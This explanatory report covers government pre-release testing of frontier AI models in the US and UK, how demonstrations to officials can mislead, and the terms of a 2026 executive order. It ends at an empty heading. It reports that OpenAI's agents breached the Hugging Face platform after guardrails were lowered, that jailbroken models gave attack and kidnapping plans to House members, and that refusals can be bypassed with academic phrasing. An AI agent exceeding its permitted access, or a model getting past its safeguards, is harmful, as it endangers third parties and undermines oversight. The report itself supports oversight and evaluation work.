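# Government reviews of frontier AI models before release: what demonstrations and tests are for, and what they can establish

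## Which government bodies see AI models early, and how this began

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show their most capable AI models to government officials before release, and often hand them over for testing. In the United States, the main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department that has had three names since 2023. Its British counterpart is the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). As of November 2026, participation in the United States is voluntary, and no federal agency licenses AI models before release.

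### Frontier models and the stages of release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments are involved because these models are general-purpose. A model that drafts letters and debugs software may also answer questions about pathogens or look for security holes in a computer network. Many of these abilities result from training on very large amounts of text and code, without the developer choosing each one.

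American law has no settled definition of a frontier model. President Biden's order of 30 October 2023, *Executive Order 14110* (2023), used the term "dual-use foundation model". It covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) that perform very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples included helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons and evading human control through deception. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Executive Order 14409* (2026), uses a much narrower term, "covered frontier model", for a model whose hacking ability passes a threshold in a classified test. A model that excelled at virology but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

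Developers release models in stages. The first is internal deployment, when the developer's own staff use the model, typically to write code and run experiments. A limited preview may follow, in which chosen customers or partners get access. At general availability, anyone can use the model through an app or a programming interface for software developers. Some models take a long time to reach this last stage, and some never do. CAISI, which is part of the measurement agency NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology), had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Some were of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. When officials speak of testing "before deployment", they mean before the public gets the model, and the developer's engineers may already have been using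 it for weeks by then.

Officials can learn about an unreleased model in several ways, which news reports tend not to distinguish. In a briefing, the developer's staff describe the model and the results of their own tests. In a demonstration, the staff show the model performing tasks they have chosen. In a pre-deployment evaluation, testers get access to the model and choose and run the tasks themselves.

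Suppose officials want to know whether a new model can break into a company's network. At a briefing, they would hear that it succeeded in the developer's trials. At a demonstration, they would watch it succeed once on a network the developer picked. In a test, evaluators would build or borrow a simulated network (a cyber range), run the model on it many times, vary the tools and time allowed, and count the successes. This would give them a success rate, which they can't get from a single run, and a fair chance of finding something the developer missed or did not mention.

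### What a review may ask

Reviewers may assess what the model can do, whether its safeguards work, and whether the developer should release it as planned. All of this is loosely called "safety testing", though the work involved varies considerably.

To measure what a model can do, testers need to draw out its best performance, which is harder with safeguards in place. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitoring that stop users from getting dangerous help. If a model refuses to write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), the tester doesn't learn whether it could write one. Developers therefore frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. But to find out whether the safeguards hold, a tester has to try to get round them in the version the public will get, so one review can need two versions of the same model. Biden's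 2023 order also treated capability and safeguards separately, counting a dangerous model as dual-use even if its developer supplied it with safeguards.

A test score cannot settle whether to release a model. A model that quickly finds software flaws helps people who repair software as well as people who attack it. Whether to release it next week, in a month, or to a few organisations first depends on how one weighs that benefit against that risk, and on what competitors are about to release. In the United States the developer makes that decision. Officials can advise, but the June 2026 order expressly rules out reading its testing provisions as authority for a mandatory licence or permit.

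### The American bodies

CAISI works mainly on the capability question and has a hand in the one about safeguards. On its own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which carries the unit's newest name, it lists six tasks. The one that matters most for early access is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security. The focus there is on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the examples. CAISI also:

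- writes guidelines and helps industry to draw up voluntary standards;
- assesses American and adversary systems and the state of international competition;
- looks for back doors and other hidden behaviour in adversaries' systems;
- works out testing methods with other agencies, and conducts evaluations with them;
- represents American interests abroad against foreign regulation that it regards as burdensome.

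CAISI has an odd mix of roles for a testing body. It measures industry's products, serves as industry's main point of contact in the government, and argues abroad against some of the rules that other countries might apply to those products. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for CAISI, including the adoption of American AI and competition with China. Testing American models before release was not a separate focus area; the closest was support for the "secure deployment" of American AI. Some of CAISI's evaluations don't require early access. NIST reported that in April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download.

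CAISI is too small to keep its own experts on everything from pathogens to nuclear material, so it draws on the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, an interagency group that it convenes. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members as of November 2024: the Defense Department, the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security, and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. They lend specialists and equipment, develop tests together, and run joint red-teaming exercises, in which testers play the attacker. Their evaluators may also join CAISI's work on a particular model.

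The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic intelligence agency, belongs to TRAINS and gained a separate role under the June 2026 order. The NSA's director decides whether a model counts as a covered frontier model, using a classified benchmark that measures only hacking capability. The NSA develops the benchmark with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

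CISA, part of Homeland Security, is responsible for defending civilian government networks and helps the operators of hospitals, utilities and other critical infrastructure defend theirs. Much of its role in the order concerns what happens after a capable model exists. The order directs it to help these operators, even small ones such as rural hospitals and community banks, get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates their repair. The order does not name CAISI. The Commerce Department is involved only through the director of NIST, whom the agencies in charge must consult.

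Two White House officials advise on the NSA's decision: the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Their offices set policy and do not run test laboratories. If anyone in the government has a say in whether a release goes ahead as planned, it is probably officials at this level, who can weigh a test result against economic and military interests.

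Congressional committees have no testing laboratory and depend on briefings, demonstrations and whatever the agencies report to them. They can question officials, set budgets and write law. As of May 2026, lawmakers had introduced bills to give CAISI a permanent legal footing, but none had passed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

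UK AISI is part of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests what models can do, how they behave and whether their safeguards hold. It gets models before release when developers agree to provide them, but like CAISI, it cannot approve or block a release. Its annual budget is about eight times CAISI's, based on figures in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

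### From the 2023 commitments to the AI Action Plan

The practice grew out of voluntary commitments from leading developers, which the Biden White House announced in July 2023. These included testing their systems before release and letting outside experts test them too. The Associated Press describes the companies of the Biden years as also agreeing to share details of their models with a new division of the Commerce Department. That division did not yet exist in July 2023, so the early commitments called for testing when there was no government laboratory to do it.

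President Biden's executive order of October 2023 made it federal policy to test AI systems and reduce their risks before use. In November, the government set up the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI, within NIST. Britain launched its own AI Safety Institute the same month, around the time it hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. The American institute's original mission was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced AI. According to MeriTalk's summary of its May 2024 strategic vision, the institute promised to test advanced models, produce guidelines on evaluation and reducing risks, and carry out technical research.

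The institute still needed developers' consent to test their models, and it obtained this from OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes these agreements as the first of their kind between the US government and the industry. They provided for access to each company's major new models before and after public release. In return, the institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart.

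That autumn Biden issued a National Security Memorandum on AI, which made the institute the private sector's main contact for testing frontier models. According to NIST slides, it also required the institute to test at least two frontier models and to coordinate with other agencies on classified testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The TRAINS Taskforce began work in November 2024.

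Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order within a week of returning to office in January 2025. The US AI Safety Institute survived, but on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Britain had already dropped "safety" from its own institute's name in February, renaming it the AI Security Institute. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation".

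Sources disagree about how much the rebranding changed. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* called it a sharp departure from Biden's approach, while Tom's Hardware judged a year later that the core function had stayed largely the same. The first view is well supported for the mission as a whole, since the official tasks now included international competition and resistance to foreign regulation. The second describes early access more accurately, because CAISI stayed in NIST, kept making voluntary agreements with developers, and renegotiated the existing ones instead of dropping them. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 then gave it the lead in assessing models for national security risks, as part of what the plan called an "AI evaluations ecosystem".

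### The steps of 2026

Most of the arrangements now in force date from 2026:

- On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which joined OpenAI and Anthropic.
- On 2 June Trump signed the order that gave the NSA its role and opened a second voluntary route to early access, for models with strong hacking abilities.
- In July CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, as Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported.
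- By 4 August the White House had finalised the voluntary framework that the June order called for, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.
- On 10 September that framework was still unpublished, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) noted.
- In late September Trump ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), with almost the same list of tasks as before.
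- The same month leading developers signed voluntary commitments at the White House on internal evaluations, outside audits and oversight by their boards.
- Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with 120 days to recommend a federal response to advancing AI, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.
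- On 12 October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials there.
- On 8 November the Associated Press reported, from two former officials, that CAISI staff had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office.

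## What a demonstration to officials or lawmakers can show

Developers were showing models to American politicians before the government had a laboratory to test them in. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, its chief executive, Sam Altman, demonstrated it to more than 20 lawmakers at a breakfast in the Capitol. The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023) described the breakfast as part of a "lobbying blitz". McKay's *OpenAI Has Demonstrated "Strawberry" AI Capabilities to U.S. National Security Officials* (2024) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI showed the officials an unreleased system, code-named Strawberry, in August 2024.

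A company may demonstrate a model to officials or lawmakers to warn the people who will have to defend against it, inform policymakers, win the government as a customer, or gain support for a release. One meeting can serve all four purposes. Reporters covered two episodes in 2026 in enough detail to tell these purposes apart, at least roughly: Anthropic's warnings about its model Claude Mythos Preview in the spring, and Altman's visit to Washington in late July.

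### The warnings about Mythos

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by 29 March 2026 Anthropic was privately warning top officials that an unreleased model, Mythos, made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. The company announced Mythos on 7 April but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations under Project Glasswing, a programme meant to let defenders find and repair flaws first. An Anthropic official told Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026) that before any outside release the company had briefed senior officials on everything the model could do, in attack and in defence. It had also held discussions with CISA and CAISI, among others. Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026) reported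 that a week or so later one of Anthropic's co-founders confirmed on the record that the administration had known. None of these accounts describes officials watching the model run at that stage, so these were probably briefings rather than demonstrations.

Some officials acted on the warning at once. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to a meeting in Washington and urged them to use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems. Miami Herald's *White House works to give U.S. agencies Anthropic Mythos AI* also describes an email that Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, sent to Cabinet departments a week later. He wrote that his office was preparing protections so that agencies could use the model, but he did not promise access or give a date. By 28 April the warning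 had also appeared in the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin for defenders in the state, though the bulletin dated the announcement a week too late.

The warning was of limited use to CISA because it came without the model. Two weeks after the announcement, the agency still had no access, while the NSA was using Mythos and CAISI was reportedly testing it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). CISA could warn hospitals and utilities that better attacks were coming, but it could not run Mythos on their software to see which vulnerabilities an attacker would find. The agency had also lost more than a third of its workforce by then, which would have slowed it down even with access. It waited about two months for the model, and Defense One (2026) reported that federal technology leaders privately complained that the National Cyber Director's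 office had not adequately briefed them on how to use it.

Access to such models does not by itself fix the flaws they find. A rural hospital that receives a list of flaws still needs someone to fix them. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that the bottleneck had become verifying, disclosing and patching the many flaws the models found.

Warning defenders has the best support of the four purposes here. The briefings came before release and covered offensive uses. According to Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing*, the company then extended access to more than 40 organisations besides its launch partners and committed up to $100 million in usage credits. The briefings also informed policy, whether or not Anthropic intended them to. Claims Journal (2026) traced the June executive order to concerns that the disclosure had raised.

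The evidence that the briefings were meant to win customers is circumstantial. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military uses of its models, and the White House had told agencies to phase out the company's tools. Having a model that agencies badly wanted improved Anthropic's position a good deal, but nobody has reported a sales pitch in the briefings. The company also had no general release to win support for, because it was holding the model back.

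### What members of Congress saw

On 22 April 2026, the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE) let House members type questions into "jailbroken" models, which no longer have working safeguards. NCITE is a research centre backed by the Department of Homeland Security and has no model to sell. Its session was the most hands-on of several on AI that lawmakers had that spring. The House Homeland Security Committee's *ICYMI—Politico* (2026) reprints an account of it. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asked how to kidnap a member of Congress and got an answer in under three seconds. NCITE had also asked two models to plan an attack on that summer's America 250 celebration in Washington. The model with safeguards refused, but the other, whose refusal mechanism someone had disabled, gave step-by-step instructions.

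This demonstration was better designed than most, because the audience chose some of the questions and the organisers compared models with and without safeguards. It gave members fairly solid evidence that people can get models without safeguards and that those models answer questions that others refuse. It did not show whether the kidnapping advice was any good, and a three-second answer about where to look for a congressman may add little to a web search. Finding out would require measuring uplift, meaning how much better a person does with the model than without it. The organisers also concealed the models' names, so members could not ask anyone to repeat the exercise.

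The session still gave members new urgency about regulating AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Representative August Pfluger told reporters, "These models are very powerful," and Representative Andy Ogles said that Congress was "light years behind". The day after the session, OpenAI and Anthropic gave the committee's staff separate classified briefings on their latest cyber-capable models. OpenAI said it had held several more briefings with House and Senate committees that week, and one with the White House.

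In May, Anthropic executives ran Mythos live for members of the same committee. A committee aide told Government Executive (*House Homeland panel gets a rare look at advanced AI tool*, 2026) that members saw how the model identifies software vulnerabilities and reasons through them. The aide concluded that federal agencies urgently needed to be able to use the most advanced American models. Watching one model find some flaws doesn't establish that, though it may well be right. The conclusion also suits a company that has such a model to offer. Members then discussed chip exports to China, safeguards, water systems and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Neither of the two people who described the meeting mentioned anyone asking how often the model failed.

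Senators Mark Warner and Tom Cotton, who lead the Senate Intelligence Committee, heard about Mythos from General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA. Warner gave no details of that briefing. Its advantage was that the NSA had the model, so Rudd could report what his own staff had done with it.

### Altman's visit in July 2026

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global public affairs, announced Altman's visit on 21 July. Altman would brief the administration and lawmakers on a new family of models and how it would affect work, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI’s Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026). Officials were then drafting the voluntary review framework that the June order called for. Lehane said it was important to have a process for getting the leading models to cybersecurity specialists.

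Constantin (2026), in *What OpenAI will show the White House this week*, relayed a more detailed preview from Axios. Altman was expected to push for quick approval of OpenAI's most powerful model. The centrepiece was its disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open for 80 years. Constantin also listed "teams of agentic AI", which divide up complex business tasks, and "knowledge per dollar", a measure of what companies get for their spending on AI. OpenAI expected to go public later that year. Wallstreetcn (2026), citing CNBC, described a broader agenda that included open-weight models, cybersecurity incidents and labour productivity, and reported that economists would be among the people Altman met.

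All of that was written before Altman arrived. On 29 July he had closed-door meetings with Senators Raphael Warnock and Bernie Moreno and was due to see Warner. He told reporters that the meetings were about upcoming models and that he had discussed the recent breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "a little bit", according to CNA's *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models*. The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*, citing CNBC, reported that Altman had already seen the proposed framework and was to meet the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

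OpenAI's Altman demonstrated a model family called Astra live to regulators in Washington, according to a 31 July report by The Information that 鲍 relayed in Chinese in *报道：OpenAI向美国监管机构演示新一代"Astra"AI模型*. In the Korean daily Seoul Shinmun, *오픈AI 차세대 모델 아스트라, 美 정부 ‘사전 위험 검증’ 첫 시험대* (민, 2026) describes the audience as White House and regulatory officials. Both articles say that Astra's agents work together on a task for long stretches. Neither says which tasks Astra performed, how long they took or whether any of them failed, so the public knows very little about what officials saw.

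OpenAI's purpose is clearer, and the best-supported explanation is that it wanted support for a release and for a light review process. On an earlier visit, in June, Altman had urged Congress to fund testing at the Commerce Department and to reject a requirement for approval before release, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. ARY News' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* reported that federal requirements could hurt profits if they delayed new models or forced changes to them. In July he returned with a model awaiting review, days before the deadline for the rules of that review.

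The agenda suggests that Altman was also informing policy. The emphasis on work and on knowledge per dollar resembles a sales pitch, though one aimed at businesses. There is less sign that he was warning defenders. The breach would have been the natural subject for such a warning, but Altman said it was not the focus of his meetings with senators that day.

On 3 August, two House members with responsibility for cybersecurity, Ogles and Delia Ramirez, wrote to OpenAI asking for a separate briefing on the incident. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026) lists their questions, including how the models had bypassed safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner. Reporters had named only senators as meeting Altman, so Ogles and Ramirez may never have had the chance to ask him these questions.

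### What one success proves

A demonstration can prove that a model can do something. If Mythos finds a real flaw in a real program in front of a committee, that one success disproves the claim that AI models cannot find such flaws, even though the presenter chose the program.

This kind of evidence is strongest in mathematics, because a valid proof is valid however many failed attempts came before it. Outside mathematicians checked the Erdős disproof, but the result is evidence only about mathematics. When OpenAI said that Astra had found new solutions to ten hard problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the model amazing but greatly overrated. According to 민, his reason was that answers in mathematics are unusually easy to check formally and training data is unusually easy to generate. In most office work, answers are harder to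 check and training data is harder to generate.

For most tasks, officials also need to know how often a model succeeds, and a demonstration can badly mislead them about this. Suppose a model breaks into a practice network in 5% of its attempts. The presenter runs it 50 times before the meeting and brings a recording of the best run. If the runs are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the presenter has about a 92% chance of having at least one success to show. On average, two or three runs will succeed.

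| True success rate | Chance that one run, shown whatever happens, succeeds | Chance of at least one success to show from 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 92% |
| 50% | 50% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 95% | over 99.9% |

The middle column shows why an unselected run is informative. A model that succeeds 95% of the time is 19 times as likely to produce a success as one that succeeds 5% of the time, so an official who sees a success learns a lot about which model is being shown. With the best of 50 runs, the ratio is about 1.08, so the official learns almost nothing from a success about which of the two it is.

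A live run removes this problem, but the presenter still chooses which task to show. If they rehearse 20 tasks and bring the one the model never fails, the audience gets a fair impression of how the model performs on that task but doesn't learn how it performs on the other 19.

Showing the best of many runs can be fair when the task is hacking, because an attacker can also try many times. If attempts take little time and money and a break-in is easy to recognise, an attacker who tries 50 times has the same 92% chance of getting in at least once, and that may be the figure that matters to a defender. It matters much less for a task such as medical diagnosis, where a user who can't tell a good answer from a bad one can't pick out the successful run. Officials need to know the number of attempts in both cases.

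A demonstration of one model also cannot show how it compares with other tools. In an unpublished draft announcement, Anthropic called Mythos "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", and officials could not confirm or refute that by watching Mythos alone. A comparison can be simple. Anthropic said that Mythos found a flaw in a line of code that automated testing tools had reached five million times without catching it. The figure, which ITPro repeated, comes from the company, but it at least gives officials something to measure the result against.

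The hardest thing to demonstrate is what a model cannot do. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability, or only because the instructions were poor or the time was too short. Refusals are also weak evidence of what a model cannot do, and a company that wants to reassure officials can always show them one. NCITE's safeguarded model refused one request for an attack plan, but hackers have got past such refusals by burying the request in dense academic language.

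### Speed, lobbying and better questions

The best argument for demonstrations is speed. Bessent and Powell met with bankers on the day Anthropic announced Mythos, while a careful measurement of its hacking ability might have taken weeks. A warning can be worth acting on before anyone has confirmed it, especially if the first steps are easy. Asking banks to check their own systems is a small burden compared with a wave of break-ins.

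Demonstrations also reach people who will never read an evaluation report. Members of Congress set CAISI's budget and would write any licensing law, but few of them could interpret a success rate on a cyber range. Pfluger drew his conclusion after "just a short amount of time typing in questions". A discussion without a demonstration can lose focus. When a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable with AI executives and academics that April, the topics included the war with Iran and AI's energy use, according to an Associated Press story on Rep. Min's official website.

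Critics call demonstrations lobbying, and some plainly are. At the time of his 2023 breakfast, Altman was asking for regulation, and in June 2026 he was asking Congress not to require approvals. A developer that shows a powerful model and makes a request on the same trip is using the demonstration to support the request. This applies to alarming demonstrations too, because a model that frightens a committee also looks worth buying.

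A company with an interest in the outcome can still show officials something true, and they don't always respond as it would like. In June OpenAI let the White House preview the abilities of its GPT-5.6 model, and the administration asked it to limit the release. Altman told his staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The objection that a company is self-interested is strongest when it wants a decision soon and the audience can't check its claims. Anthropic's warnings are less open to this objection than most, since the NSA soon had Mythos and could check them itself.

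Officials can get much more out of a demonstration by asking a few questions:

- **How many times did you run this, and how often did it fail?** The answer should include tasks that the staff tried in rehearsal and dropped. Even Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026), which relays a striking result from a government exercise, gives no number of attempts.
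- **What did people do?** A person who picks the target, points to the faulty file or corrects the model halfway has done part of the work.
- **What did it cost, in money and time?** An attack that takes a thousand dollars of computing is within reach of far more people than one that takes a million.
- **Were the safeguards on, and is this the version the public will get?** OpenAI had lowered its models' guardrails for the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, as an oversight letter published by Rep. Casar's office pointed out.
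- **How do last year's model, a free tool and a skilled person do on the same task?**
- **May we choose the next task?** This is the quickest check on rehearsal, and NCITE's session showed that lawmakers can manage it without training.

A developer can answer the first five questions from its own logs, and officials will mostly have to believe the answers. In September, Altman told Axios (2026) to "take our word for it" about the more capable models still to come. Officials who want to count the failures themselves need access to the model and people who know how to run it.

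## The two routes by which US agencies get early access

US agencies can get early access to models by two voluntary routes. CAISI's agreements with five developers cover several kinds of national security risk, while the executive order of 2 June 2026 covers only hacking. NIST has described the CAISI agreements in press releases but does not appear to have published them. The White House published the order, though not the framework that agencies then wrote to carry it out.

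### CAISI's agreements with developers

In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, which record what both sides intend to do. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) described the two agreements as not legally binding, so the institute probably could not have sued a company for withholding a model.

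The agreements provided for access to each company's major new models and joint research on ways to measure and reduce risks. In its announcement, NIST did not define "major" or give a minimum period between access and release, so a company could have met the terms as NIST described them by handing over a model the evening before launch.

The memoranda still went further than any earlier arrangement. Sixteen companies had by then made voluntary safety commitments to the Biden administration, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*, but those commitments did not give a government laboratory access to their models. The US institute's knowledge of unreleased models had come partly from Britain, where UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in June 2024 and shared the results with the US institute.

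By May 2026 both companies had new terms. A spokesperson said the two partnerships were "ongoing" and reflected "updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST said the parties had renegotiated to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. Outsiders can compare only the announcements. The 2024 announcement promised safety feedback in collaboration with UK AISI. The 2026 one doesn't mention UK AISI, and lists information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and a clear government understanding of AI capabilities and the state of international competition. The work may have changed less than the wording, since NIST (2025) was still crediting joint research with UK AISI on the security of both companies' systems three months after CAISI got its new name.

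On 5 May 2026, when Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined, NIST described the arrangements in more detail. CAISI can test a model after deployment as well as before it. The later tests are useful because developers adjust a model's safeguards after release and users find new ways round them. NIST says developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced safeguards, but this doesn't mean they have committed to doing so.

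The agreements also support testing in classified environments. Some test questions must be kept secret. A question that checks whether a model knows a hidden step in building a weapon reveals part of that step to anyone who reads it, and if the test runs on a developer's ordinary servers, the company's engineers might be able to read the question in the logs. NIST did not explain how the classified tests work. Either the model has to run on government machines, or the developer has to offer it in a government-cleared computing facility.

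Feedback passes through the TRAINS Taskforce, and any changes a developer makes in response are voluntary. NIST added that the parties drafted the agreements flexibly to keep up with advances in AI. This flexibility probably helps when testers want a kind of access that nobody thought of in 2024, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell what a developer has promised.

The figure of more than 40 completed evaluations comes from the announcement. NIST gave it directly after a sentence about testing before release, testing after deployment and "other research", so it is not a count of reviews before release. If all of the evaluations came after the first memoranda, CAISI completed about two a month. NIST did not list them by model, developer or date, or say how many led to a change in a product.

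CAISI has published a few of its evaluations. NIST released a joint American and British evaluation of OpenAI's o1 model, which included practical research tasks in biology. The evaluation includes only the American institute's biology findings, because UK AISI chose not to publish its own. CAISI has also published an evaluation of DeepSeek. By November 2026, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

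In *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*, Rozen (2026) reported that by 11 May the Commerce Department's link to the 5 May announcement led to an error message, and later to CAISI's home page. Neither the department nor the White House answered her news agency's questions, and she reported no change to the agreements themselves. NIST's full text survived because a commercial press-release service had carried it.

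The public descriptions of these agreements omit several terms that would matter to anyone relying on the agreements. They don't specify how long before release CAISI gets a model, whether it gets models intended only for internal deployment, whether it needs the developer's consent to publish a result, or what either side must do if a test uncovers something serious a day before launch.

### What the June 2026 order provides

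The third section of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* deals with early access. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and to design a voluntary framework with developers.

The agencies first measure a model with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method. They had to choose a score, or a combination of scores, above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". There are reasonable grounds for keeping the tasks secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to score just under the threshold, and the tasks might reveal flaws or techniques that the NSA would rather keep secret. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

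It isn't entirely clear who runs the test. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet from the same day, describes a process against which industry may assess its own models. The order mentions only a process "to assess" them. The difference matters because a developer that runs a classified test itself needs staff with security clearances and will learn what the tasks are, while a government tester needs access to the model.

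The order is also somewhat unclear about who decides. It directs the three agencies to "determine the threshold" and then leaves "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, in consultation with CISA and White House officials. Read strictly, this means the director sets the threshold, but the order does not specify who applies it to a particular model. Most readers think the director also decides which models meet it, as Mingyan Liu concludes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). That is the more practical reading, because someone has to decide on each model and the order names no one else.

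Under the order's framework, developers "would be able to" do three things. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development qualifies as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer can also work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early so they can strengthen their defences.

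The 30 days apply to models that are already covered, but the government can't tell whether a model is covered without testing it or at least seeing test results. The order doesn't specify whether this first test comes before the 30 days or counts toward them. If it comes before, a developer planning a launch might be dealing with the government for six or seven weeks rather than four.

### Thirty days before what?

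The order counts the 30 days back from the planned release to trusted partners, which may come well before public release. Many reports wrongly count them back from public release, and even careful accounts blur the difference. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, counts back from when the developer releases the model "more broadly", though it goes on to describe the partner stage. The summary line of CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* mentions only previews before public release.

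Suppose a developer plans to give a model to banks and security companies on 1 October and to the public on 15 November. Under the order, government access can begin on 1 September, 30 days before these partners get the model and 75 days before the public does. If the 30 days were counted back from public release instead, access would begin on 16 October, when the partners had already had the model for two weeks. It would then be too late for the government to warn them about the model or help choose them.

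The mistake matters most for a model like Mythos, which went to selected organisations and had no public release date to count back from. If a developer releases a model to partners and the public on the same day, both methods give the same answer.

Thirty days is also a maximum. A developer that gives the government access for only two days still complies with the order, which does not require it to wait for the results before going ahead with release. The order doesn't set a minimum gap between release to partners and release to the public either. If partners have the model for only a week, they will have little time to fix what they find.

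### Confidentiality, partners and the clause on licensing

A developer that hands over an unreleased model takes a risk, because a rival or a foreign government would pay a great deal for a copy, and a leak about the model's abilities could move share prices. The order therefore makes access subject to "appropriate" protections covering confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and insider risk (the danger that someone with legitimate access steals or leaks the model), with limits on use and disclosure.

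Limits on use are particularly relevant to the NSA, because a model that finds unknown flaws in software is also useful for gathering foreign intelligence. The order leaves the details to the framework, which presumably determines whether the agency may use a model in its own operations after receiving it for assessment. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a developer that felt wronged would have little recourse under it. Other laws, such as those that protect trade secrets, would still apply.

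The choice of partners also matters commercially, because a bank that gets the model a month early can repair its systems before banks that have to wait. The Federation of American Scientists objects that there are no public criteria for choosing partners, and wants NIST to publish some based on what an organisation does. The order calls only for the developer and the government to "collaborate", and does not specify who decides if they disagree. Because the arrangement is voluntary, the developer can probably refuse to supply a partner it doesn't trust, even if officials press for it.

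The clause against mandatory licensing, which ends the section, only stops an agency from citing section 3 as its power to require a licence. It does not stop Congress from passing a licensing law or limit the powers agencies already have under other statutes, so it is narrower than some summaries suggest. Even without a licence requirement, developers may not be entirely free to refuse early access. Levi and colleagues warn that those who do may be worse placed for government contracts.

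### The May draft and the objections to it

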